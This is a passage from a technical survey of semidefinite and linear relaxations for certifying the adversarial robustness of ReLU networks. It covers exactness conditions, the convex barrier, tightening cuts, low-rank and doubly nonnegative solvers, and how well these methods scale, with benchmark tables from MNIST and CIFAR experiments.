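- The LP-trained network has the same size. Wong and Kolter had trained it to make the linear programming bound small.
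- The adversarially trained network is the one with 350 hidden neurons from the previous section. Its training included images that projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, had perturbed by up to 0.3 per pixel.

The test allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first row of the table gives the share of 1,000 test images that the PGD attack caused the network to misclassify. The other rows give the share that each method failed to certify, so the true error lies between the first row and the lowest of the others.

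| Method | Gradient-trained | LP-trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| SDP | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear program | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Gradient bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The linear program and the gradient bound each worked only on the network trained for it. The linear program did well on its own network because Wong and Kolter's training had left few neurons that could switch. On a typical image, 20% of the hidden neurons in the LP-trained network could switch, against 75% in the gradient-trained one. The SDP gave useful certificates on all three networks, and on the LP-trained one it did slightly better than the bound that the training had minimised.

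The adversarially trained network, which is also the deepest, has the widest interval, from 9% to 18%. Part of that width may be due to the weakness of the attack. On the images that the SDP could not certify, PGD reduced the margin between the right class and its closest rival to 1.2 on average, compared with 4.5 on the certified images, so a stronger attack might well have succeeded on some of the uncertified ones. An SDP took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and a linear program took about 5 minutes.

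The 100% figure for the linear program makes it look somewhat weaker than it is. Both programs used crude interval bounds for the hidden neurons, to keep the comparison even, and better bounds would tighten the linear program's triangle relaxation.

### The barrier for neuron-by-neuron relaxations

Salman and colleagues removed that handicap. They used linear programs to compute the tightest bounds that the triangles allow for every hidden neuron before solving the final program. One of their networks was adversarially trained and had two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and the perturbation was again 0.1. The best linear program left 62% of the MNIST test images uncertified, against 71% for the fast approximate method. An exact solver, limited to one hour, found real errors on 16% and failed to certify 34%. The true error is therefore far below the best bound the triangles can give.

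On a network of the same size trained with Wong and Kolter's procedure, the best linear program left 17% uncertified, and the true error was 14%. Training can therefore produce networks on which a generally loose relaxation is accurate, so Salman and colleagues do not think the barrier rules out certified training.

The barrier applies to every method that replaces each activation function by a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound over an interval of its own pre-activation. Taking the dual of the exact, non-convex verification problem does not avoid it. Salman and colleagues prove that attaching a multiplier to each equation z = ReLU(a) gives the same bound as the triangles. The multipliers enter linearly, so the dual minimises a linear function over the graph of each ReLU separately. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, and the convex hull of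 the ReLU graph over the pre-activation interval is the triangle.

Semidefinite certificates are not limited by the convex hull of each neuron's curve, because they also put multipliers on products of variables. The term λz(a − z) is quadratic, and a quadratic function can have a lower minimum on a curve's convex hull than on the curve itself. Since a is a combination of the inputs, the term also contains products of each neuron's output with the inputs, and a single PSD condition constrains all of these terms jointly.

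The SDP falls outside the barrier, but it still has a gap because it drops the rank condition. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) extend the barrier to relaxations that bound several neurons jointly in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, and call the result a universal convex barrier.

### A hyperbola decides when the relaxation is exact

In the vector picture, the relaxation is exact if the optimal vectors all lie on the line through e. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, works out when this happens and also requires the rank-one solution to be the only optimal one. If there are several, a standard interior-point solver converges to one of maximum rank, which does not give an actual input even though the bound is correct.

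The analysis concerns a modified attack problem, which is to find the smallest change to x̂ that brings the network's output within a distance ρ of a target ẑ. In ordinary verification, the attacker only has to push a score past a threshold. The outputs past the threshold form a half-space, which is a ball of infinite radius, so the ordinary problem is the limit of the modified one as ρ grows.

Take a single neuron with ẑ > ρ. The relaxation looks for the vector x closest to x̂e for which some allowed z lies within ρ of ẑe. (Zhang writes the ReLU condition as z(z − x) ≤ 0, so z may also lie inside the sphere.) If ẑe is outside the sphere, its distance from the sphere is |ẑe − x/2| − ½|x|. Requiring this to be at most ρ and doubling both sides gives

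|2ẑe − x| − |x| ≤ 2ρ.

Points whose distances to two fixed points differ by a constant form a hyperbola. Here the foci are 0 and 2ẑe, so the relaxation projects the point x̂e onto a region bounded by a hyperbola.

The branch nearest to x̂e curves around the origin, and its vertex (ẑ − ρ)e is the correct answer. If x̂e is close to the vertex, the vertex is the nearest point on the branch. If x̂e is further from the vertex than the radius of curvature there, points on the sides of the branch are nearer, and the relaxation returns a vector off the axis. The condition for exactness is therefore ẑ − x̂ < ẑ²/ρ.

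For example, let x̂ = −1 and ẑ = 1. With ρ = 0.4, the neuron must output at least 0.6, the true distance is 1.6, and the relaxation is exact. With ρ = 0.8, the true distance is 1.2, but the relaxation gives about 1.04. Its optimal mixture has an average input of −0.28 and an average output of 0.24, whereas a real neuron would output 0 for that input. The relaxation is loose for every ρ strictly between ½ and 1. When ρ ≥ 1, the starting point already meets the target, so the distance is zero.

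For a whole hidden layer without biases, Zhang proves exactness under either of two conditions. One is that the output at x̂ is already within ρ of the target, so no change is necessary. The other uses the smallest target activation ẑₘᵢₙ and a number κ ≥ 1, which is large if W stretches some directions much more than others. It requires

ρ < ẑₘᵢₙ/(2(1 + κ)) and |(Wx̂ − ẑ)ᵢ| < ẑₘᵢₙ²/(2ρκ) for every neuron i.

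The matrix WWᵀ must also be invertible, which rules out layers with more neurons than inputs. The second condition is quite restrictive because it forces ρ below a quarter of ẑₘᵢₙ, so every neuron is active at every output that counts as a success. The ReLU then has no effect at these outputs, the successful inputs form the convex set ‖Wx − ẑ‖ ≤ ρ, and ordinary convex optimisation could find the nearest successful input.

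The relaxation did better in Zhang's experiments than the theorem guarantees. Zhang started from MNIST images and used the activations of other images as targets. Many neurons in such targets are typically zero, and the theorem's second condition fails. Even so, for the first layer of a convolutional network, all solutions had rank one to numerical accuracy.

The SDP is still not always exact for ordinary verification of networks with one hidden layer. The two-neuron example has one hidden layer and a gap of 0.41, and Zhang reports that the relaxation of the ordinary problem is often loose.

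### Why a second layer hurts

In the same experiment, no solution had rank one when the network had two or more layers. Zhang explains this with the network ReLU(ReLU(x)), which computes the same function as ReLU(x). In the relaxation for one layer, z has to lie in a ball around the target. With the extra layer, z is the input of another ReLU, so it only has to lie in a region bounded by a hyperbola.

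In the earlier example, with x̂ = −1, the relaxed distance is |z| + cos θ, where θ is the angle between z and e. Tilting z away from e lowers cos θ but increases the smallest |z| that meets the target. With ρ = 0.4 and a ball, |z| increases by more than cos θ falls, so the best z lies along e and the distance is the correct 1.6. With the hyperbola, |z| increases less, and the minimum distance falls to 1.43 at an angle of about 59°. For this x̂ and target, the two-layer relaxation is loose for every ρ between 0 and 1, although the second layer does nothing.

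This result is limited in two ways. The program that Zhang analyses has no separate bounds on the hidden neurons, and the 2018 certificates for the deepest network depended on those bounds. Also, a rank-two solution shows that the relaxation is not exact, but the gap may still be small enough for the relaxation to give a proof.

### Conditions for DeepSDP

*Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* applies the same collinearity test to the lifted program whose dual is DeepSDP. For one neuron and an interval of inputs, it proves that a rank-one solution exists if the pre-activation at the midpoint of the interval is not negative. This condition is stricter than necessary for bounding the largest output, because the single-neuron formula in the previous section gives the correct maximum u on [l, u] whenever l ≥ −3u. On [−4, 1], where l < −3u, the formula gives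 1.04 instead of 1.

For a box of inputs, the paper proves that the SDP relaxation is exact when the weight matrix is diagonal, again under the midpoint condition. Each neuron then depends only on its own input coordinate, so the problem splits into a separate one for each neuron. The triangle relaxation is also exact in that case, so the result does not identify networks on which the SDP is worth the extra computation.

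The relaxation for one layer is not exact for every weight matrix when the input set is a ball, although the paper contains a theorem that it is. A counterexample on the unit disc uses three unit vectors w at 0°, 60° and 120°, with two neurons, max(0, w·x) and max(0, −w·x), for each. The six neurons sum to |w₁·x| + |w₂·x| + |w₃·x|, whose largest value on the disc is 2. In the relaxation, let x₁ and x₂ be perpendicular to e and to each other, with length 1/√2. Every pre-activation then has length 1/√2 and is perpendicular to e, so each neuron can output half of that length, or 0.354. The six outputs sum to 2.12, and this solution also satisfies DeepSDP's constraints on pairs of neurons. The counterexample doesn't contradict the exactness that *SDP-CROWN* proves for a ball, because there each neuron has its own input coordinate.

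When neurons share inputs, tightness has so far been proved only for larger programs. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) proves tightness for a relaxation whose matrix also contains products of up to four variables. The result covers one-layer networks in which each undecided neuron shares inputs with at most one other undecided neuron, where "undecided" means that the neuron may be active or inactive in the input region. The proof also requires a regularity condition on each such pair.

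## What closes the gap, and at what price?

A relaxation gap means some mixture of hypothetical runs scores higher than any real run of the network. We can shrink the gap by adding a constraint that every real run satisfies but the mixture violates. Such constraints are easy to find, but each one makes the program slower to solve. An interior-point solver, the standard choice for SDPs of moderate size, needs on the order of n³m + n²m² + m³ operations per step for an n × n matrix and m constraints.

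### Smaller matrices and the triangle

Batten and colleagues reduced the matrix size n before adding constraints. No ReLU condition contains a product of neurons in non-adjacent layers, so their 2021 relaxation replaces P with one matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers, built from (1, xⁱ, xⁱ⁺¹). Successive matrices must agree on the layer they share. If they do and each is PSD, we can fill in the missing entries of P so that it is PSD too, so the bound stays the same. For a network with 784 inputs and eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, P has 1,585 rows, while the first of the smaller matrices has 885 and the other seven have 201 each.

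Adding the upper line of the triangle, P[z] ≤ u(P[a] − l)/(u − l), repairs the weakness of the SDP on single neurons, but requires one extra constraint per neuron. The line has no effect in the two-neuron example, because the optimal mixture has average outputs of 1.21, below the line's limit of 1.5.

### Multiplying constraints

Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022), in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, start from this layer-based program and multiply its linear constraints with each other. If two quantities are nonnegative on every run, so is their product, and the product is linear in the entries of P. This technique is called reformulation-linearisation. For example, if a neuron's output z is at most u and an input x to it is at least l, then (u − z)(x − l) ≥ 0, which multiplies out to

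P[zx] ≤ u·P[x] + l·P[z] − l·u.

Suppose that x and z must both lie between 0 and 1, and take two equally likely hypothetical runs with (x, z) = (1, 1.2) and (0, 0.5). The first run violates the limit on z, but the averages of x and z are 0.5 and 0.85, which are within the limits. The quadratic bound E[z²] ≤ E[z] also holds, since 0.845 ≤ 0.85. The new cut requires the average of (1 − z)x to be nonnegative. Here it is −0.1, so the cut excludes this mixture.

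For a first layer with 784 inputs and 100 neurons, the full list of such products gives about 870,000 inequalities. Lan and colleagues therefore keep only products that link a neuron with the layer before it, and start with the inputs that have the largest weights. They add 10% of these cuts, solve the program, and go to 20% if the bound is still too weak. On small random networks, the first 20% of the cuts brought most of the improvement, and deeper networks gained more.

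The paper's list also omits the useful products sᵢsⱼ ≥ 0, where s = z − a, on the grounds that P ⪰ 0 implies them, but this is true only for i = j. In the two-neuron example, the average of s₁s₂ in the optimal mixture is −0.21. That mixture satisfies the triangle lines and all the products the paper does use, so the bound stays at 2.41.

### Forcing the runs to agree

A mixture can only cheat if its runs differ. Two papers from 2023 limit how far they can differ in chosen directions.

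*A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio, 2023) uses branch and bound without splitting neurons into active and inactive. For a neuron with input a and output z, the quadratic z(z − a) curves downwards in at most one direction. Let t be the position of a run of the network along that direction. For z = max(0, x₁ + x₂), t is proportional to 1.37(x₁ + x₂) + z. Write E for the average in the relaxation. If E[t²] = E[t]² for every neuron, the average of z(z − a) is at least its value at the averages of z and a. The relaxation sets the average of z(z − a) to zero, so its value at the averages is at most zero. Since the averages also satisfy z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a, they form an actual run of the network, and the relaxation is exact.

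The condition P ⪰ 0 guarantees E[t²] ≥ E[t]². To bound E[t²] from above, the method computes an interval [l, u] containing t and adds the constraint E[t²] ≤ (l + u)E[t] − lu. This leaves a slack of at most (u − l)²/4. Splitting the interval in half cuts the maximum slack to a quarter but requires solving two SDPs instead of one. The algorithm repeatedly splits the interval where the violation is largest. It would in principle converge to the true worst case, but in practice it stops at a limit on the number of splits.

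Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (*Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification*, 2023) pick one combination of variables for each pair of layers and require it to have the same value in every run of the mixture. For the last pair, this combination is the score plus terms that vanish on real runs. The requirement is not convex, but they reach it by solving a sequence of convex SDPs, each about as large as the layer-based one. Every intermediate result is a valid bound, so the algorithm can stop as soon as the specification is proved. On most of the tested networks, the algorithm needed fewer than one extra SDP per image on average, because the layer-based program had already settled most images.

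### Which of these results are comparable

The table gives the share of the first 100 MNIST test images that each method certified against box perturbations. It also gives the solver time per image where the conditions were similar. The second column is the share that a PGD attack failed to break, so no method can certify more. β-CROWN is the predecessor of α,β-CROWN and combines bound propagation with branch and bound.

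| Hidden layers | Attack limit | Layer-based | Products (2022) | Repeated SDPs (2023) | Branch and bound (2023) | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 100, 50 | 94% | 91%, 1,866 s | 94% | 92%, 2,471 s | 92%, 2,161 s | 88%, 8 s |
| 5 × 100 | 91% | 75%, 1,414 s | 90% | 83%, 3,749 s | 80%, 1,379 s | 78%, 238 s |
| 8 × 100 | 86% | 35%, 446 s | 70% | 47%, 625 s | 47%, 625 s | 69%, 461 s |
| 5 × 200 | 96% | 92%, 3,180 s | not tested | 94%, 5,597 s | 93%, 3,875 s | 84%, 190 s |

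The two 2023 columns are comparable because both papers used the same images, the same bounds on the hidden neurons and the same type of processor. Their timings are only rough. For the layer-based program on the 5 × 100 network, the repeated-SDP paper gives 1,414 seconds and the branch-and-bound paper gives 1,034 seconds. The table uses the layer-based times from the repeated-SDP paper.

The 2022 column looks the strongest, but it comes from a different machine and a different way of bounding the neurons. For the 8 × 100 network, the 2022 paper states a perturbation of 0.015, and the later papers state 0.026. This may be a slip, because the layer-based method certifies 35% in all three papers. The products of constraints are probably the most effective of the three additions, but nobody has shown this in a direct comparison, and neither 2023 paper tests against the 2022 method. Adding the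 products took 50% to 75% more time than the layer-based program on the same machine.

Better bounds on the hidden neurons take little compute and account for part of the gains. In the 2022 experiments on the 200-100-50 network, the layer-based program certified 80% with interval bounds. Adding products raised this to 88%, while better neuron bounds alone raised it to 91%.

The abstract of the 2022 paper reports an improvement from 0% to 82% on a network of about 10,000 neurons. The 0% comes from a linear program. Plain interval arithmetic already certified 80% on that network, which had been trained to make such bounds tight. The SDP added two percentage points and took almost 100 minutes per image.

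All of these methods solve a separate program for each wrong class, so verifying one digit takes nine programs. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) proposes a quadratic model that covers all target classes at once.

### Low-rank search with a dual certificate

The optimal P often has low rank, and in the two-neuron example it has rank two. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2022) exploits this by writing P = UUᵀ, where U has only r columns, which also makes P automatically PSD. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons, P has about 485,000 distinct entries, while U with ten columns has fewer than 10,000.

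With r = 1 the problem is exact verification, and with r equal to the number of rows it is the full SDP. For intermediate r, the optimum lies between the true worst case and the SDP bound. The constraints are quadratic in U, so the problem is not convex and a solver may stop at a local optimum. Like a failed attack, the value at a local optimum does not prove that the network is robust.

However, the solver also returns multipliers, which can be used to prove a bound no matter how they were found. As in the small example in the first section, they define a matrix S. If S is PSD, the bound is valid. If the smallest eigenvalue of S is −δ, then ⟨S, P⟩ is at least −δ times the trace of P, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is one plus the average squared length of the runs, and it stays below some number R² because the input region is bounded. Weakening the bound by δR² therefore makes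 it valid.

The quality of the bound depends on where the solver stopped. Under a condition on the constraints, the multipliers at a global optimum of the SDP give exactly the SDP bound. Chiu and Zhang prove that this condition holds for verification, provided that the solver does not get stuck exactly at the corner of a ReLU. If the local solution is not globally optimal, S has a negative eigenvalue, and adding its eigenvector to U as a new column gives a direction in which the solution improves. The search can then continue with r + 1 columns.

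Because all values of r share the same dual problem, the low-rank method's certified bound can never be better than that of the full SDP, but it takes less computation. On an adversarially trained network from Salman and colleagues' study, with a ball as the input region, a PGD attack left 77.4% of the images correctly classified. Linear programming certified 20.9%, α,β-CROWN certified 67.2% before it ran out of time, and the low-rank method certified 76.2%. The low-rank method used at most ten columns and took about as long as the best linear relaxation. These figures are not comparable with those in the table above, because a ball gives the SDP an advantage that a box does not.

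### An exact and convex formulation

Brown and colleagues remove the gap entirely and keep the problem convex. They describe a run by z and s for each neuron and the distance to each limit of the input region, all of which are never negative. They then restrict the mixture to runs in which all these quantities are nonnegative. Such mixtures produce the completely positive matrices, which have the form BBᵀ where B has no negative entry.

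Each linear equation of the network, such as z − s = Wx + b, becomes two constraints. One fixes the average of z − s − Wx at b, and the other fixes the average of its square at b², entry by entry. The variance is then zero, so every run in the mixture obeys the equation. The ReLU condition requires the average of zs to be zero, and since z and s are nonnegative in each run, zs must be zero in each run. Every run in the mixture is therefore a real run of the network, and the average score cannot exceed the true maximum.

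The objective and all the constraints are linear in P, and the completely positive matrices form a convex cone. Exact verification is therefore a linear program over a convex cone, and any local optimum is global. The problem is still NP-hard. Convex optimisation methods need an efficient way to test whether a point is feasible. For the PSD cone, this only requires computing the smallest eigenvalue, but for the completely positive cone the test is itself NP-hard. The program is not much larger than the network, so a polynomial-time solver for it would verify every ReLU network in polynomial time and prove that P = NP. *Convex Formulations for Training* (2024) similarly expresses training as a convex problem that remains NP-hard because of complete positivity.

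### Keeping only the nonnegative entries

Any completely positive matrix is PSD and has no negative entries. A matrix with these two properties is called doubly nonnegative. If we require only these properties, we get an SDP again, with one extra linear inequality per entry.

Every doubly nonnegative matrix with up to four rows is completely positive. The doubly nonnegative program is therefore exact for a single neuron on an interval, because four nonnegative quantities, z, s, x − l and u − x, describe the neuron. The constant 1 needs no row of its own, since it is a multiple of the sum of the last two.

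The two cones differ for matrices with five or more rows. An example is the 5 × 5 matrix whose rows correspond to positions on a ring, with 1 on the diagonal, 0.6 between neighbours and 0 elsewhere. It has no negative entries and its smallest eigenvalue is about 0.03, so it is doubly nonnegative. If it were BBᵀ with a nonnegative B, each column of B could be nonzero only in two neighbouring positions, because nonzero entries in two non-neighbouring positions would make a zero entry of the matrix positive. A column with entries p and q satisfies 2pq ≤ p² + q². Summing over all columns gives 2 × 5 × 0.6 ≤ 5, which is false, so no such B exists.

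In the two-neuron example, the new inequalities remove more than half of the gap. Two of them are s₁(1 + x₂) ≥ 0 and s₂(1 − x₂) ≥ 0, and the old optimal mixture violates both. With z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + s₁ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + s₂, the following identity holds:

2.1625 − z₁ − z₂ = 0.8(1 − x₁²) + 0.1125(1 − x₂²) + s₁(1 + x₂) + s₂(1 − x₂) − 1.6(z₁s₁ + z₂s₂) + 0.8(x₁ + s₁ + s₂ − 1.25)² + 0.8(s₁ − s₂ + 0.375x₂)².

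In any actual run of the network, z₁s₁ and z₂s₂ are zero and every other term on the right is nonnegative, so the output is at most 2.1625. The exact optimum of the doubly nonnegative program is √10 − 1 ≈ 2.1623. The true maximum output is 2, and the earlier bound was 2.41.

Brown and colleagues tested the program on 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons. It was often exact, and its median error was orders of magnitude smaller than that of the published relaxations. Raghunathan and colleagues' program was never exact on these networks. Dropping the requirement that the entries be nonnegative produced relative errors between 243 and about 51,000, and dropping the squared network equations was almost as harmful. The published relaxations also omit some of these constraints but did far better. Unlike the stripped programs, they include bounds on individual neurons.

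Brown and colleagues give no run times, but the program is large. For the 200-100-50 network with 784 inputs, the matrix would have 2,269 rows instead of 1,135, and about 2.6 million entries that must not be negative.

### Solving the doubly nonnegative program at low rank

*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) applies the low-rank idea to this larger program, using a factor with two columns. The difficulty is certifying that a solution is globally optimal. In Chiu and Zhang's problem, the multipliers at a solution are unique, except at the ReLU corners. Here there are so many nonnegativity constraints that a family of multipliers usually fits the same solution. The solver returns one member of this family, and the resulting matrix S may have a negative eigenvalue even when the solution is globally optimal.

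They therefore search the family for the multipliers that make the smallest eigenvalue of S as large as possible. This search is a convex problem because S depends linearly on the multipliers. If that eigenvalue is not negative, the solution is globally optimal and its value is a proven bound.

On 100 ReLU networks, the method matched the exact answer of a mixed-integer solver in 95% of instances, while the standard SDP left significant gaps. The method sometimes stopped at a local optimum that was not global, and its certification step identified these cases. Its solving time grew roughly linearly with network size, compared with roughly cubic growth for an interior-point solver on the same program.

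A match with the exact answer is not a proof, because a two-column factor can give a value below the optimum of the doubly nonnegative program, and then no multipliers can certify it. This happens in the two-neuron example, where the only optimal matrix has rank three, so the two-column optimum is strictly below 2.1623. With a third column, multipliers could certify the bound of 2.1623.

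## How large a network can semidefinite methods verify now?

With a general-purpose solver, semidefinite verification takes minutes to hours per image, even on networks with a few hundred neurons. Solvers that never form the matrix explicitly can handle about 10,000 neurons. A hybrid method from 2025 has handled 65,000 by using semidefinite programming only to derive a formula for bound propagation. However, it discards most of the relaxation and has been shown to work well only when the input set is a small Euclidean ball.

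### The cost of a dense matrix

The computational burden comes from the size of the matrix P. The largest network in *SDP-CROWN*, ConvLarge, classifies the colour images of CIFAR-10 and has 2.47 million weights and biases. Its P needs one row for the constant 1, one for each of the 3,072 inputs and one for each of the 62,464 hidden neurons, or 65,537 rows in total. At eight bytes per number, P alone fills 34 gigabytes.

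An interior-point solver also stores a square matrix with one row per constraint. Three ReLU conditions and one bound per neuron, plus the input box, come to about 250,000 constraints, so the matrix takes about half a terabyte.

Time grows faster than memory, because the work in a dense eigenvalue calculation grows with the cube of the number of rows. ConvLarge needs about 190,000 times as much work as the 200-100-50 network, whose matrix has 1,135 rows, so a calculation that took a tenth of a second would take more than five hours. The time for an interior-point step grows even faster, because the number of constraints also rises.

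In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) state that interior-point methods take time that scales as n⁶ and memory that scales as n⁴ for n neurons. These exponents fit programs whose number of constraints grows like n², such as those with a constraint for every pair of neurons.

### Splitting the matrix along the layers

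The layer-based program from the previous section can replace P with smaller matrices because of a property of graphs. The graph here has a point for each row of P, and two points are connected if the program uses the product of their variables. The program constrains only the entries of P that belong to connected points. The other entries are free, but some choice of them must make P PSD.

Checking each fully connected group of points separately is not always enough. For example, four variables in a ring could each have an average square of 1, with the four products of neighbours required to average 1, 1, 1 and −1. Each pair passes its own test, since [1 1; 1 1] and [1 −1; −1 1] are both PSD. But an average product of 1 means that the two neighbours are equal in every run, so the first three products make all four variables equal, and the last product would have to average 1 as well. No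 choice of the two free entries therefore makes the full 4×4 matrix of average products PSD.

The separate checks are not sufficient for the ring because no line crosses it. A graph is chordal if every ring of four or more points has such a line, and for chordal graphs the separate checks are sufficient. Two neurons and two inputs they share form a ring of four, so the graph of a ReLU network is usually not chordal. It becomes chordal if we also connect all neurons within each layer. Each fully connected group then consists of the constant 1 and two neighbouring layers, which gives exactly the matrices of the layer-based program.

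Using smaller matrices helps most when a network has many narrow layers. In ConvLarge, the two largest neighbouring layers have 32,768 and 8,192 neurons, so one of the smaller matrices would still have 40,961 rows. The computation grows with the cube of the matrix size, so this would reduce it only by a factor of about four.

### One program for all classes

Boyer and colleagues cover all wrong classes in a single program by adding a variable βⱼ for each wrong class j. Exactly one βⱼ equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the score of the strongest wrong class is the sum over j of βⱼ times the score of class j. These products are quadratic, and the last of the small matrices can include them.

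Boyer and colleagues also remove neurons that stay active on the whole input region, since each one is a linear function of the layer before it. Substituting that function creates products between neurons in non-adjacent layers, and the small matrices have no entries for those. They replace these products with linear upper and lower bounds. The resulting program is smaller but looser.

The table compares this program with the layer-based program, alone and with 10% of the products of constraints from the previous section. Those two programs treat each class separately. Each cell gives the number of images certified out of those the network classified correctly, and the average time per image. The two MNIST networks have nine layers.

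| Network | Single program | Layer-based | Layer-based with products |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons per layer | 25 of 96, 5,896 s | 41 of 96, 559 s | 41 of 96, 3,699 s |
| MNIST, 200 neurons per layer | 71 of 100, 5,054 s | 56 of 100, 906 s | 56 of 100, 12,184 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 121 of 139, 2,091 s | 72,136 s for one image | 92,776 s for one image |

On the smaller MNIST network, the single program was slower than both alternatives and certified fewer images. On the larger network, it certified 15 more images, but it also included 60% of the products of constraints, so the gain may not come from combining the classes.

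The single program is clearly faster for CIFAR-100. It takes about as long as three runs of the layer-based program, which needs about 730 seconds for each of 99 wrong classes. However, this is weak evidence about useful networks, because the one tested classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly, and the test allowed each input value to change by only 0.001.

### Deep networks leave the solver no room

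An interior-point solver searches through matrices P whose eigenvalues are all positive. A program is strictly feasible if at least one such matrix satisfies all its constraints. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) found that strict feasibility is lost as networks get deeper.

One study trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on MNIST. The first experiment used images of 5 × 5 pixels and 512-bit arithmetic to measure how large the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible P can be. The second used full-size images and ordinary arithmetic to count how often a solver reached a solution.

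| Layers | Largest possible smallest eigenvalue | Solved, layer-based program | Solved, without bounds on hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 82% | 100% |
| 10 | about 0 | 2% | 100% |
| 12 | about 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | no solution | 0% | 66% |

The eigenvalue shrinks by a factor of 12 to 23 with every two layers. At that rate it would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ with ten layers, which is smaller than the error of the high-precision solver. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the program has no interior or an extremely thin one, though a solver struggles in both cases.

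Because every neuron has bounds, the feasible matrices P are bounded too, so by semidefinite duality the program and its dual have the same optimal value even without strict feasibility. But optimal multipliers may then not exist. The bound may keep improving only as some multipliers grow towards infinity, and rounding errors grow with them. Depth can loosen the bound or make the solver fail, but it does not invalidate a checked certificate.

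Ueda and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect. First, if a neuron has an upper bound of zero, the constraints force its average square to be zero, and a PSD matrix with a zero on its diagonal has a zero eigenvalue. But their experiments removed every neuron that a fast method could identify as inactive. An inactive neuron that the method missed has a positive upper bound in the program, so this explanation does not apply to it. Second, a neuron with very small weights has a small average square, which limits the smallest eigenvalue of P. Every extra layer adds neurons that could limit it in this way.

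The most successful remedy was to drop the upper and lower bounds on hidden neurons. Ueda and colleagues conclude that these bounds do little for precision and harm the solver. But the program of Raghunathan and colleagues certified few images without them. Ueda and colleagues measured the loss of precision only on problems that every method had solved, so very few of those problems came from networks with ten or more layers. Their layers were also much narrower than those of Raghunathan and colleagues. The bounds are probably still worth including when the solver can handle them.

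### Solvers that never write the matrix down

Dathathri and colleagues avoid storing P by working only with the multipliers. First rescale every input and neuron so that its known range becomes [−1, 1], and let v = (1, x) contain the constant and all N of these variables. For fixed multipliers λ, the score plus the multiplied constraints is a quadratic:

c(λ) + ½vᵀM(λ)v.

The bound also uses a number κᵢ for each entry vᵢ of v. Let diag(κ) be the diagonal matrix with entries κᵢ. If diag(κ) − M(λ) is PSD, then vᵀM(λ)v is at most the sum of the κᵢvᵢ². Since vᵢ² ≤ 1, the score is at most c(λ) + ½(κ₀ + … + κ_N). If the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M(λ) is −δ, with δ > 0, adding δ to every κᵢ makes the matrix PSD, much as in the low-rank method, and raises the bound by ½δ(N + 1). The solver can therefore stop at any time with a valid bound.

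Each step needs the smallest eigenvalue and its eigenvector, which an iterative method finds by repeatedly multiplying M by a vector. Since Mv is the gradient of the quadratic, a forward and a backward pass through the network compute it without forming M. Memory then grows linearly with the number of neurons, and the calculation runs on the same hardware as training.

The repair term makes small errors matter more in large networks. With 10,000 neurons, an eigenvalue of −0.001 worsens the bound by 5, which often exceeds the margin between two classes. An iterative method also overestimates the smallest eigenvalue until it converges, so a rigorous certificate needs a careful final calculation.

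Dathathri and colleagues tested the solver on convolutional networks that were adversarially trained but not trained to be easy to verify. On MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1, it certified 88% of the images, compared with 1% for linear relaxations. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255, it certified 40%, compared with 6%. The solver also bounded the stability of an image-generating network, a specification with a quadratic objective, and its bounds were close to the values that attacks found.

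*SDP-CROWN* gives a limit of about 10,000 neurons for both this solver and Chiu and Zhang's low-rank method. Ueda and colleagues expect a lack of strict feasibility to cause more trouble for first-order solvers than for interior-point solvers, but they did not test any first-order solvers.

### SDP-CROWN: one extra number per layer

SDP-CROWN, the 2025 hybrid, changes only one formula in bound propagation. It is meant for input regions that are balls, where ordinary bound propagation can give bounds that are too loose by a factor of up to √n in n dimensions, as in the earlier example on the disc.

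Let a be the vector of pre-activations in one layer, and suppose that it lies in a ball of radius ρ around â. Given coefficients c and slopes g, we need a constant h such that

cᵀReLU(a) ≥ gᵀa + h for every a in the ball.

SDP-CROWN uses

h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖â‖²) + (φ₁² + … + φₙ²)/λ], with φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λâᵢ, gᵢ + λâᵢ, 0).

The formula is valid for every λ > 0, and λ is the one extra parameter per layer. The paper derives it from the dual of a semidefinite relaxation, but a direct check is short. Write each pre-activation as aᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ, where pᵢ = max(0, aᵢ) and qᵢ = max(0, −aᵢ). At least one of the two is always zero. On the ball, ½λ(‖a − â‖² − ρ²) is never positive, so adding it to cᵀReLU(a) − gᵀa can only lower the value. The result is a constant plus a separate term for each neuron:

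- (cᵢ − gᵢ − λâᵢ)pᵢ + ½λpᵢ² if the neuron is active,
- (gᵢ + λâᵢ)qᵢ + ½λqᵢ² if it is inactive.

The minimum of sp + ½λp² over p ≥ 0 is −s²/(2λ) if s is negative, and zero otherwise. Taking the worse of the two cases for each neuron and adding everything up gives h.

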